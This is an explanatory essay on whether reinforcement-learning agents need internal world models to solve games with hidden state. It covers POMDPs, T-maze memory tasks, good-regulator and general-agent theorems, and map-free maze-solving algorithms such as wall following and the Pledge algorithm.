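# Must an agent build an internal world model to solve games with hidden state and no map?

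## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Many games show the player only part of the situation at a time. A game might be set in a building of twelve rooms, where the player has no floor plan and sees only the room it is in. One room contains a key, another has a locked door, and several rooms look exactly alike. The only thing in the game worth a point is behind the door. The player may pick up the key within a minute and then fail to find the door for an hour. The score stays at zero until the end, whether or not the player is getting closer.

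Researchers disagree about what an agent (a program that perceives and acts) needs inside it to win such a game. An old and popular answer is that it needs a model of the building and of what keys do to doors. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the world in their heads and test actions on them before acting. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) makes a strong modern version of this claim. It argues that because the true state of the world is generally hidden, competent behaviour cannot rest on raw observations alone and requires an internal belief about what the state might be, along with a way to update that belief. Whether this is right depends largely on what "belief", "model" and "requires" mean.

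### Describing a game with hidden state

The standard formal description of such a game is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, adopted it from operations research and defined it by six parts. The first three are a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The fourth is a reward function R(s, a), which gives the expected immediate reward. The last two are a set of possible observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can over the long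 run.

In the key game, a state specifies which room the player is in, where the key is, and whether the door is open. The observation is the player's view of the current room. The *hidden state* is whatever affects what happens next but does not appear in that view.

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed so far. The simplest kind uses only the present observation, so the agent does the same thing in every place that looks the same. Kaelbling and her co-authors call this "hardly a promising approach". They add that a little randomness improves it, because an agent that sometimes acts differently in identical-looking places can at least escape a loop. To do better, the agent needs a *memory state*, which is anything it carries from one step to the next.

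The most thorough memory state is the *belief state*: the probability of each possible hidden state, given everything the agent has seen and done. After action a and observation o, the agent computes its new belief b′ from its old belief b by

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

That is, the agent adds up the probabilities of all the ways it could have arrived in s′, multiplies the sum by the probability of seeing what it now sees in s′, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Kaelbling and colleagues give a small example. Four squares lie in a row, the third is the goal, and the other three look alike. A step east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and a wall at either end stops the agent. An agent that starts out equally unsure among the three ordinary squares, steps east and doesn't see the goal should now assign them probabilities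 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, from west to east. After another such step, the last square has probability 0.736. An agent with a correct belief state gains nothing from remembering more of its past.

The strong claim is attractive because the belief update uses T and O, which together fully describe how the world responds. If acting well meant computing belief states, it would require a model.

But it does not always mean that, as a counterexample from the same authors shows. An agent stands before two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The reward is 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening, which identifies the tiger's side correctly 85 per cent of the time. Opening a door blindly is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average. After one growl on the left, opening the right-hand door is still worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. When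 one side leads by two growls, the agent can be 97 per cent sure where the tiger is, and opening the other door is worth about 6.7. The best long-run policy is to listen until one side leads by two, then open the other door. An agent can follow this optimal policy with a counter that runs from −2 to 2, without computing probabilities or storing T or O. The size of the counter depends on the game; if listening is only 65 per cent reliable, the lead has to be five.

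Kaelbling and her colleagues found the rule by running an algorithm on a complete and correct model of the problem, so the agent can follow the rule without having the model itself. An agent that has to find its own rule can't rely on their work, and discussing that case requires some further terms.

### Models and learners

Here, a *world model* is information inside an agent that makes it possible to predict, at least approximately, the consequences of the agent's actions. A *map* is a world model of a place: which locations exist and how they connect. An *implicit model* is one that nobody built in but that an observer can recover from the agent's choices or internal activity. Some writers define world models more broadly. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, counts any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state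 or dynamics in support of understanding, prediction or decisions, and remarks that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model. Under such a broad definition, the claim that successful agents have world models is very hard to refute and therefore not very informative.

A *model-based learner* is built to predict consequences, and it uses the predictions to plan or to train its policy. A *model-free learner* improves its policy, or its estimates of how much reward each action will bring, directly from experience, and has no component trained to predict consequences. Either kind of learner can use a recurrent network, a neural network that feeds some of its activity back into itself and so has a memory state. Bakker's *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* describes both uses. The network can be trained to predict the next observation and reward, with the learner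 then using those predictions to learn how to act, or it can be trained only to estimate the value of each action. Bakker chose the second, partly because such a learner might work out the hidden state only as far as that helps it get reward, without learning to predict features of the world that are irrelevant to reward.

A reward is *sparse* when it comes rarely, often only after a long correct sequence of actions. The key game has the sparsest reward possible.

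### One bit in a T-maze

In 2001, Bakker adapted the T-maze, which psychologists had long used with rats, into a test for learning programs. The agent starts at the foot of the T, where a sign indicates whether the goal is to the left or to the right. A corridor of identical-looking squares leads to a junction that looks the same whichever way the sign pointed. The agent earns 4 points for the correct turn and loses a tenth of a point for the wrong turn or for standing still. The maze is still in use, and *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes a version with a corridor of ten squares.

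Suppose an agent without memory turns left at the junction with probability p. The junction looks the same in both kinds of episode, so p cannot depend on the sign, and the agent's chance of being right is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½ for any p. Randomness helped the agent that was going round in circles, but it doesn't help here. An agent with one bit of memory can be right every time by setting the bit according to the sign, keeping it unchanged in the corridor, and using it to choose the turn. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) includes a version of this task in which the best policy without memory has an expected return of 0.5 and the best policy with memory has an expected return of 1.0.

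That one bit contains no information about the corridor, such as how long it is, what the next square will look like, or what happens to an agent that turns round and walks back. So an agent can need memory without needing a world model. The bit does predict which arm holds the reward. But if that makes it a world model, then the term covers any information that a successful policy uses, and the claim that success requires a world model becomes a tautology. For the claim to have content, the model must support predictions beyond the one choice it serves, for instance about actions the agent does not take.

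A longer world does not necessarily require more memory either. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes T-mazes strung end to end, with a new sign at the start of each corridor that makes the previous sign useless. One bit is enough for any number of corridors if the agent overwrites it each time. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, prove a more general result about agents that copy an expert. The least memory such an agent needs depends on which past differences will affect the expert's later actions and won't be revealed by later observations in time, rather than on how complicated the world is.

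In one test by Li and her co-workers, a simulated robot arm handles an object with one of up to 512 hidden masses. The mass changes how the arm moves but never which action the expert picks, so the agent needs zero bits of memory about it. With 512 masses, the trained agents stored 0.03 bits about the mass while grasping. When the same memory also had to identify the mass, it stored 8.71 bits, so knowing the hidden state took far more memory than acting well. However, these agents learned by copying an expert, which gave them the right action at every step, so they never had to discover from a rare reward which differences are worth remembering.

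An agent may also store the bit in its position instead of its internal memory. If the corridor is wide enough, it can walk along the left wall after a left sign and the right wall after a right one, then tell from its position at the junction which sign it saw. The T-maze in *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) prevents this by holding the agent in a separate room after the sign and then transporting it to the middle of the maze.

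### The argument, step by step

The case for the strong claim has four premises.

1. A single observation does not determine the right action.
2. So the agent must carry information forward from earlier observations.
3. Rare rewards cannot teach it, step by step, which information to carry.
4. Only learning how the world is laid out and how it responds can fill that gap.

The T-maze is designed to make the first premise true, but other games have to be checked individually. Ni and colleagues point out that many popular benchmarks, including Atari video games, demand very little memory. Their analysis of a game called Key-to-Door is more surprising because the game closely resembles the example above. The agent can fetch a key in the first phase, collects apples for small rewards in the second, and reaches a door in the third. Ni and colleagues estimate that the best policy needs only a short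 memory, because the current surroundings in each phase are nearly enough to show what to do.

The second premise follows from the first if the agent has to play as well as possible. The inference is much weaker if the agent only has to reach the goal eventually. Random search and wall following in an unknown maze test the inference in this weaker case.

The T-maze gives mixed evidence on the third premise. Bakker's model-free learner used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design that can hold a value unchanged over many steps. It learned the task in all ten runs for corridors of up to 50 squares, and less reliably up to 70. So a late reward can teach an agent what to remember, at least over moderate distances. But Bakker also tried a simple table-based learner with a built-in memory bit that it could switch on and off. That bit was exactly the memory the task required,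 yet this learner did the worst of the three systems he compared, which suggests that learning to use memory is harder than having enough of it.

Ni and colleagues tested memory separately from *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which earlier action deserves the credit for a later reward. In their Passive T-Maze, the agent sees the sign at once, and model-free agents built on Transformers (networks that can look back over a stored history) succeeded even when they had to remember it for 1,500 steps. In their Active T-Maze, the sign is one step behind the starting point, so the agent must first walk the wrong way to read it, and this detour pays off only at the junction. When the game lasted 250 steps, both Transformer and LSTM agents failed. They reached the junction, and the Transformers had more than enough memory, but the agents had not learned that the first step mattered.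 Theory about how much experience a learner needs when rewards are rare and delayed bears on the same premise.

None of the agents in that comparison was model-based, however, so the failure doesn't show whether a model would have prevented it. That question falls under the fourth premise, which matters most to the argument. Direct comparisons of model-based and model-free learners test this premise, both in games with rare rewards and in tasks that strain memory. Theorems that recover a model from a capable agent's choices also bear on it. If they apply, any competent agent has a model, however it became competent. Researchers also look for the model itself in trained networks and in rats, insects and people in mazes. Unfamiliar games without instructions test all four premises at once, which makes them realistic but makes it hard to tell which premise a failure should count against.

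### What "must" can mean

The claim that an agent must build a model can mean at least three things. It may mean that no other way of succeeding exists. A single model-free success refutes that, however slow or lucky, as has already happened for one small game, the T-maze. It may mean that every other way takes too many steps, too much training time or too much memory. Testing this means comparing methods on these measures, and the answer can change with the size of the game. Or it may mean that training and evolution tend to produce successful agents that have a model, whether or not they needed one. A network could contain an excellent map and still have been able to succeed without it.

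The three claims are easy to confuse. Finding a map inside a trained network supports the claim about tendency, but doesn't by itself show that the map was necessary. A wall-following program that gets out of a maze proves that the maze can be solved without a map, but leaves open whether the same method would be practical in a building with a million rooms.

"Build a model" is also ambiguous, because an agent can learn on two timescales. Over thousands of plays, it can learn the rules of the game, such as that keys open doors. If the layout changes with every play, it also has to learn facts about the current building during that play, such as that the key is two rooms north of the stairs. Zhu's formal description includes this distinction. The environment stays fixed within an episode but may vary between episodes, and the agent isn't told which environment it is in, so it has to infer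 what matters from its own history.

A recurrent network stores the two kinds of knowledge in different places. Willamette University's *Long Short-Term Memory*, a brief introduction to such networks, explains that the connection weights change slowly with experience and form a long-term memory, while the activity of the units reflects recent events and forms a short-term one. In the T-maze, the weights come to hold the rule "turn the way the sign pointed", and the activity holds "it pointed left" for one trip down the corridor. An agent may therefore have a good model of the rules but no map, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. This division breaks down if the agent always trains on a single layout, because the weights can then store the map along with the rules.

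### Brooks's alternative

The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected the idea that an agent needs an internal world model. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he described a series of mobile robots that ran without supervision in ordinary offices. Each robot ran several simple activities in parallel, and each activity linked sensing directly to movement. One kept the robot from bumping into things, and another made it wander. No central part assembled the sensor readings into a picture of the office, so the robots had none to plan with.

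Brooks thought that researchers write down a tidy formal model of the world, assume that the senses will somehow supply it, and then work on planning inside it. Having assumed a model from the start, they would naturally conclude that intelligence needs one. A robot that keeps looking can instead consult the office itself, which is complete and always up to date.

The key game makes this position more plausible than it may sound. Suppose an agent picks up any key it sees, tries any door it comes to, and otherwise leaves the room by a random exit. If every room can be reached from every other, the agent will eventually arrive at the door carrying the key. It has no map, makes no predictions, and doesn't even need to remember that it has the key. A fair objection is that whoever chose these habits knew what keys are for, so the model is in the designer's head, as in the tiger problem. That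 means someone had to know the game's rules, but neither the designer nor the agent had to know the layout.

An agent at the junction of a T-maze can't see the cue it passed earlier, so the task seems a natural reply to Brooks. But if the cue is still there, the agent can go back and look. In the simulated T-maze of *More Than Irrational* (2025), an agent with perfect memory inspects the cue and goes straight to the goal. An agent with a 70 per cent chance of losing its memory learns to go back and check again, making up for bad memory with extra walking. Only the agent with no memory ignores the cue and guesses.

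Brooks could also accept that a robot may remember something. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his later complaint that critics often took him to advocate no representation at all. He objected to the assumption that an agent needs an objective model of the world, with individual things in it that the agent identifies and tracks over time. A remembered bit is not such a model, so an agent that solves the T-maze with one is compatible with his view. Refuting him would require a game in which agents that remember only such bits fail, or need impractical amounts of resources to succeed.

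## Theorems that recover a model from a capable agent's choices

A proof that every capable agent contains a world model would answer the question without experiments. Several researchers have offered such proofs. Each assumes an agent that performs well and derives from its behaviour something that might count as a model. How much a proof settles depends on how many different things the agent must do well and on what counts as a model.

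### The good regulator theorem

The best-known of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to events it can't prevent. An event s and a response r together determine an outcome z. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the light vary from shot to shot, and the hunter adjusts for them so that the outcome is always a hit. Conant and Ashby called regulation successful when the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), is as low as possible. Entropy is zero if the outcome never varies and grows as outcomes spread out.

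Conant and Ashby's proof is by contradiction. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event with r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and that these lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from one response to the other, in the right direction, makes the distribution of outcomes more lopsided, which lowers its entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore randomise only between responses that have the same outcome, and it gains nothing by doing so. Removing the surplus responses leaves a function h from events to responses. Conant and Ashby called h a model of the system, and concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

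But a function from events to responses is just a deterministic policy. It gives a response to each event but doesn't predict what would follow any other response. The rule "turn the way the sign pointed" in the T-maze is such a function, so the theorem yields nothing beyond the one remembered bit. A regulator that responds to every event the same way also qualifies, if that keeps the outcomes steady.

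The theorem also covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby admitted that others can do equally well without being models, though they called these unnecessarily complex. Their regulator can respond to the event itself, so nothing relevant is hidden from it. Low entropy means constant outcomes, which need not be good. For example, a heating system that always brings a bedroom to 45 degrees has an entropy of zero. Conant and Ashby partly recognized the problem with their definitions, since they remarked that one could make almost any assertion true, including their title, by adjusting what the words mean.

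In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth said the 1970 paper had perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". Another forum post, *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, calls the main theorem correct but trivial. Wentworth also proposed repairing the theorem by adding an information bottleneck, which means the regulator must compress its observations into a limited memory before acting. Suppose, for example, that an agent must decide what to write in a small notebook before it learns which of many tasks it will face. It can't write down the right action, because that depends on the task, so it has to record what it knows about the situation. That record is much closer to a model in the ordinary sense. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* drops a further assumption of the 1970 proof, that the event and response together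 determine the outcome.

Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle, which *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) describes as the rigorous counterpart of the 1970 claim. A controller that must perfectly cancel a whole class of disturbances has to contain a working copy of whatever generates them. This holds for linear systems, but extending it to nonlinear ones requires further assumptions about their structure. Ruffini's own theorem covers a wider range of systems because it uses a weaker definition of a model. A regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator shortens the shortest possible description of the world. Any shared information counts, and Ruffini states that the regulator need not reproduce how the world behaves.

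### Beliefs that an observer supplies

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) replaced Conant and Ashby's notion of a model with one based on beliefs. Their agent has an internal state x, which determines its next action and changes with each sensor reading. The environment has a state y, which the agent may see only in part. An observer decides which combinations of x and y count as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R of successful combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

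The observer can then use R to assign beliefs to the agent. When the agent is in state x, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x. Virgo and colleagues prove that after an action and a sensor reading, the new belief still includes every environment state that a careful reasoner starting from the old belief could not rule out. In the T-maze, suppose success means not having taken the wrong turn. R then pairs the memory "left" with situations in which the goal is on the left, so the observer says that the agent believes the goal is on the left, which seems a fair description.

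The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one internal state and senses nothing. As long as it holds the door, an observer can interpret it as believing that the door is in one of the positions from which it will stay open. This belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such an interpretation trivial, and they use it to explain why researchers in artificial life keep building agents that succeed without any apparent model. Their example of the opposite extreme is a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue and who could not solve the case otherwise.

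The observer chooses what counts as success, chooses R, and supplies the account of how the environment behaves, which the theorem then attributes to the agent. Virgo and colleagues accept this and write that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent. If a world model has to be information inside the agent, then a doorstop doesn't have one. Because the theorem attributes a model to every successful system, including a doorstop, it is of little help in deciding whether a game-playing agent needs one.

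### An agent that takes orders

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define a model much more specifically, as an estimate of a POMDP's true transition probabilities, T(s, a, s′), with bounded error. They reject the 1970 theorem because a constant policy can satisfy it. They prove that anyone who can question a sufficiently capable agent can recover such an estimate from its choices alone, though the capability required is high.

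The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, fixed rules and at least two actions. Every state can be reached from every other, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The agent is given goals instead of a reward. It is *goal-conditioned*, meaning that it takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action, which it is assumed to choose without randomising.

The simplest goal is to bring about some state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can be chained, so that the agent must achieve them in order. They can also be joined by "or", so that achieving either is enough. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A good robot takes the option more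 likely to work.

An agent has a *maximum failure rate* of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent succeeds at a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a maximum failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

### How a choice gives away a probability

Suppose a door sticks, and a push opens it with probability p. An experimenter who wants to know p gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. The agent can ring a bell and then open the door at most k times in its next 50 pushes, or switch on a lamp and then open the door more than k times in its next 50 pushes. Between pushes, it can take as long as it likes to return to the closed door.

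The agent cannot affect whether a push succeeds, so its first action amounts to a bet on the number of successes. It should bet on more than k successes when k is small, and on at most k when k is close to 50. As the experimenter raises k, the agent switches from the lamp to the bell near the median number of successes, which is about 50p. Dividing the switching point by 50 gives an estimate of p.

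If p = 0.5 and k = 24, "at most 24" comes true with probability 0.444 and "more than 24" with probability 0.556. When k is 25, the two probabilities swap. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 needs a success probability of at least 0.9 × 0.556, or about 0.50, so it has to choose the lamp at 24 and the bell at 25. The experimenter sees the switch at 25 and estimates p as 25/50 = 0.5, its true value.

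Richens and colleagues' general guarantee is looser, because it has to cover every case:

|estimate − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

Here n is the depth of the goal, counted in sub-goals. Each push takes two, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result. The bell or lamp adds one to the total, so fifty pushes give a depth of 101. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.075.

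Under the formula, greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 gives the same guarantee once its goals reach a depth of 901. But the agent can still be ignorant of rare events. If the door opens on one push in a hundred, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability, so a competent agent may act as if the door never opened. This matters for games with sparse reward, where success can depend on a rare event. Deterministic rules avoid this problem because the bound is zero when p is 0 or 1.

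The proof only needs the agent to be competent at a small set of bets for each transition, not at every goal of a given depth, so the theorem is stronger than its headline claim. The ability the proof relies on is comparing odds.

But Richens and colleagues also prove that when an agent pursues only what happens immediately after its first action, its choices place no useful bound on any transition probability, even if the agent is optimal. Such an agent has to know which action is best but not how good it is. For example, suppose two buttons each light a lamp with the same probability p. An agent that must have the lamp lit at the next step can press either button, and its choice is optimal whatever p is, so an observer who sees the choice learns nothing about p.

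### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tested agents in a single randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents at each of eleven amounts of experience, ranging from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. They then had the agents choose between a simpler pair of bets, one on a run of successes and the other on a run of failures. If the probability of success, p, is 0.2, seven failures in a row (probability 0.21) are slightly more likely than a single success, and eight in a row (0.17) are less likely. An agent that gets both comparisons right shows that p lies between 0.188 and 0.204.

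With goals of depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the agents with the least experience and 0.066 for those with the most. For the most experienced agents, the error fell to 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. The procedure worked even though all the agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about the failure rate. This is encouraging because real agents are likely to have such failures too.

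However, the agents in this experiment were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and then calculated its bets from the estimates. The procedure used only the bets, and it roughly recovered the agents' estimates. The size of the remaining error is consistent with this, because ten thousand steps spread over 100 combinations of state and action give about 100 tries each, and estimating a probability near 0.2 from 100 tries leaves an average error of about 0.03.

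An agent also probably couldn't have learned the deepest bets by trial and error. A goal of depth 600 involves about 300 attempts, and if each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, the chance of 300 failures in a row is below 10⁻²⁸. An agent that learned only from its successes would almost certainly never see such a bet succeed. So the experiment shows that the extraction procedure works, but it doesn't test whether a model-free learner can become competent enough for the theorem to apply.

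### Randomised agents and hidden state

Richens and colleagues proved their theorem only for agents that see the full state, so it does not cover games with hidden state. They said it was unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. A February 2026 preprint by Cifuentes, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise and then to environments with hidden state.

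An agent can avoid committing itself by tossing a fair coin on every bet. Its chance of success is then ½F + ½(1 − F) = ½, where F is the probability that "at most k" comes true. No agent's chance of success can exceed 1, so the coin-tosser's failure rate on these bets never exceeds one half, and its choices contain no information about p. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that meets this condition must favour the better bet whenever the odds are uneven enough, and the experimenter looks for the point at which its preference changes.

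The guarantee is weaker than before. For m pushes, at a depth of 2m + 1, the error is at most

√[ 2p(1 − p)L / m ] + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = log[ 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ].

With 50 pushes, p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.12 instead of 0.075. Lowering it to 0.075 takes about 110 pushes, or a depth of roughly 220. As the failure rate approaches one half, L grows without limit and the guarantee becomes useless.

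Cifuentes then shows that the same bound holds when the agent can't see the state. Even if the agent is in a pitch-dark building where every observation is the same, the transition probabilities can still be recovered from its choices. If every state can be reached from every other, an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the closed door and push it, and will keep coming back to do so, even if it never knows where it is. Moving at random also gets it out of places where two states look alike and a fixed response would trap it. Its chances of success are therefore the same as if it could see the state, and its first action is still a bet on p.

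Cifuentes calls the result "somewhat counterintuitive" and concedes that the agent reasons only once, at the first step, when it decides which bet is better. After that, moving at random works as well as anything else, because the goals have no penalty for taking longer. Cifuentes notes that the theorem might not hold if the agent had to trade success against speed.

Another concession, more important for games, is that the goals refer to hidden states, such as the true position of the door, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals refer instead to what the agent observes, the argument can fail. In a building where every observation is identical, either every policy achieves a given goal about observations or none does, so an optimal agent doesn't need to know anything. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an experimenter could recover in less extreme cases. But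 goals in games are usually about what the player can see, such as a change in the score.

Even where the theorem holds, it implies only that the agent has the POMDP's transition function, meaning the odds of what happens in each hidden state. The agent may still lack a useful belief state and have no idea which state it is in. A player lost in a building usually knows well enough what doors do and needs to find out where it is. The theorem also takes the agent's competence as given, so it doesn't explain how the agent could learn the odds for a door it has never knowingly seen.

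Cifuentes also strengthens the original result by showing that bets between a single run of successes and a single run of failures, like those in Richens and colleagues' experiment, are enough to recover the transition probabilities of a fully visible environment. For an agent that doesn't randomise and has a failure rate below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n as the depth n grows, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

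### Recoverable from the policy, or used by the agent

The information that an outsider can recover from an agent's choices may not be a model that the agent has. An agent could consist only of a table that lists a first action for every possible bet. The table would contain no transition probabilities, and the agent would never compute a prediction. Yet an experimenter could work out how often the door sticks by offering it the right bets. One can reasonably object that the experimenter built a model from the table and that the agent never had one.

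Wentworth raised a similar objection to Conant and Ashby's theorem, pointing out that a regulator can satisfy it without reconstructing the system's variables internally. Virgo and colleagues hold more generally that a model always depends partly on the observer. Richens and colleagues say only that their theorem proves the policy encodes a world model. This leaves open whether the agent uses the model, for instance to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

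Their reply to the stronger objection, that the information isn't in the agent at all, is convincing. The experimenter's procedure is the same for every agent and environment, and its only source of information about the odds is the agent's policy. If the door stuck more often, an equally competent agent would have to switch at a lower k, and the same procedure would return a lower probability. So the procedure can't be supplying the answer. With the doorstop, by contrast, the observer supplies the whole account of how doors behave.

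Richens and colleagues draw a similar contrast with older theorems in decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's from 1954, which fit beliefs and desires to anyone whose choices are consistent enough. These beliefs need not match the real environment, and it may be possible to fit them even to an agent that acts at random. The probabilities recovered from a competent goal-conditioned agent, however, must match the environment within the error bound.

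The table therefore contains a world model, if that means information from which someone can predict the consequences of the agent's actions. Extracting those predictions takes many questions. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, and finding the probability of each may take dozens of bets. The agent has no mechanism for putting these questions to its own table, so when it faces a goal that isn't listed, it can't use the probabilities that the other entries imply. An implicit model could help an agent with tasks it never trained on, as Richens and colleagues suggest, but only if the agent has some way to extract information from it.

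A more direct way to test whether an agent uses its internal information is to change that information and see whether the agent's choices change to match, as researchers have done with models decoded from network activity. Richens and colleagues worry that such tests are circular, because expecting sensible choices after the change already assumes that the agent has a causal model of its world. That objection applies to a researcher who takes the agent's response for granted, but not to one who makes the change and observes the response, since the agent may well fail the test.

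### One game, one goal

The player in a game with a hidden key and a locked door has one goal and never has to bet on how often doors stick, so its choices reveal much less. In the tiger problem, for example, the agent listens until one side leads by two growls. An observer who knew the rewards could infer from this rule that listening is more than 65 per cent reliable, because at 65 per cent the best policy waits for a lead of five. An observer can therefore infer something about the world from an optimal policy for a single goal, but only what the policy depends on, and usually as a range instead of a number.

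An agent can also achieve a single goal without knowing anything about the layout. The agent that relies on simple habits and random exits eventually gets through the locked door, so without a time limit its failure rate on that goal is zero. The same is true of a goal with a thousand sub-goals, such as eventually reaching the cellar, then the attic, then the cellar again, and so on. In an environment that meets the theorem's conditions, an agent that moves at random is certain to complete the whole sequence. Depth alone therefore doesn't force an agent to have a model. The proof also needs goals that make the agent choose one uncertain option and give up another.

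Many games fail the theorem's condition that every state be reachable from every other. In a T-maze, nothing the agent does can turn a left-pointing sign into a right-pointing one, so the states with one sign can't be reached from the states with the other. Similarly, if a building's layout changes with every play, the agent can't get from one layout to another within a play. Treating the restart as part of the environment gets around this, but then the goals that reveal a model extend over many plays, and a player trying to win the current play has no reason to be good at achieving them.

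Richens and colleagues' conclusion that there is "no model-free path to general agents" is better supported than the corresponding claim about a single game. An agent that can follow almost any instruction in its environment, and choose well between risky alternatives, must have learned how that environment responds, even if it was trained without a model. Some games also push a player to learn this. If the player has to choose between a short route that may be blocked and a long one that is always open, and then make fifty more choices of the same kind, we can start to infer the odds of a blockage from its successes. If it only has to reach one door and can take as long as it likes, these theorems don't show that it needs a model. If its moves are limited, an agent that picks exits at random may run out of moves, depending on the size of the building and how efficient a search without a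 map can be.

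## Algorithms that solve an unknown maze without a map

Searching without a map is harder when different places look alike. In Cifuentes's minimal example, an agent has to take different actions in two consecutive rooms that look the same. A fixed rule without memory never reaches the goal, but an agent that tosses a coin for every action reaches it with probability one.

If a wrong action changes nothing, the coin-tosser needs two attempts per room on average, or four steps in total. An agent that knows the right order needs two steps and one bit of memory to record whether it has left the starting room. If a wrong action in the middle room instead leads back to the start, the coin-tosser's average rises to six steps.

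*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) attaches rewards to a similar pair of rooms. In each room, one action takes the agent to the other room and earns R points, while the other action leaves it in place and loses R points. The right action differs between the rooms. Suppose R is 1 and each step counts nine-tenths as much as the step before. An agent that can tell the rooms apart earns 10 in total. Without memory, an agent that always takes the same action can gain a point once but then loses one at every step, for a total of −8 at best. Tossing a coin earns 0 on average, and alternating between the two actions earns at least 8. These gaps grow without limit as R increases. Alternating takes one bit of memory, and that bit recovers most of what the agent loses by not seeing which room it is in.

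*Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that Michael Littman showed in 1994 that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method finds it quickly in every case. The paper also notes that memoryless policies often do fairly well in practice. Places that look alike cause no problem if the same action suits them all. One of Littman's test problems was a grid world with 46 squares but only 30 different views, and the best memoryless policy there reaches the goal from every square, in about nine steps on average.

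### Following walls

The best-known way to solve a maze is to keep one hand on the wall while walking. If every wall connects to the outer wall, the walls form one continuous surface, and following it eventually leads to the exit. The walker needs to know only which way it is facing. The *3D Maze* screensaver in old versions of Microsoft Windows moved through its random mazes this way, and some trained agents learn to do the same.

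The method can fail when the maze has loops. An agent that starts with its hand on a free-standing pillar walks round it forever.

The Pledge algorithm gets out of this trap by counting turns. The agent chooses a direction, say north, and walks until it hits a wall. It then turns left and follows the wall, keeping it on its right. It adds one to its count for each right turn and subtracts one for each left turn, including the first one. When the count returns to zero, the agent is facing north again, and it leaves the wall and walks on.

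A lap around the outside of a pillar, with the pillar on the right, adds four to the count. The count starts at −1 and changes by one at a time, so it must reach zero, and the agent then leaves the wall. An agent that ignored the count and left the wall whenever it faced north could get caught in a hook-shaped wall. It would keep walking north into the hook, following the wall around and leaving it at the same place.

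The Pledge algorithm leads out of any flat maze that has an exit, but it may miss a goal in the interior. Blum and Kozen (1978), in *On the power of the compass*, solved that problem for mazes on a grid. As LaValle (2020) explains in *Algorithms for maze searching*, a robot using their method tracks its latitude, meaning how many squares north of its starting point it is, and its number of right turns minus left turns. This difference is 4 after a clockwise loop and −4 after an anticlockwise one. The robot only needs to store the remainder after dividing the difference by three, which is 1 for a clockwise loop and 2 for an anticlockwise one.

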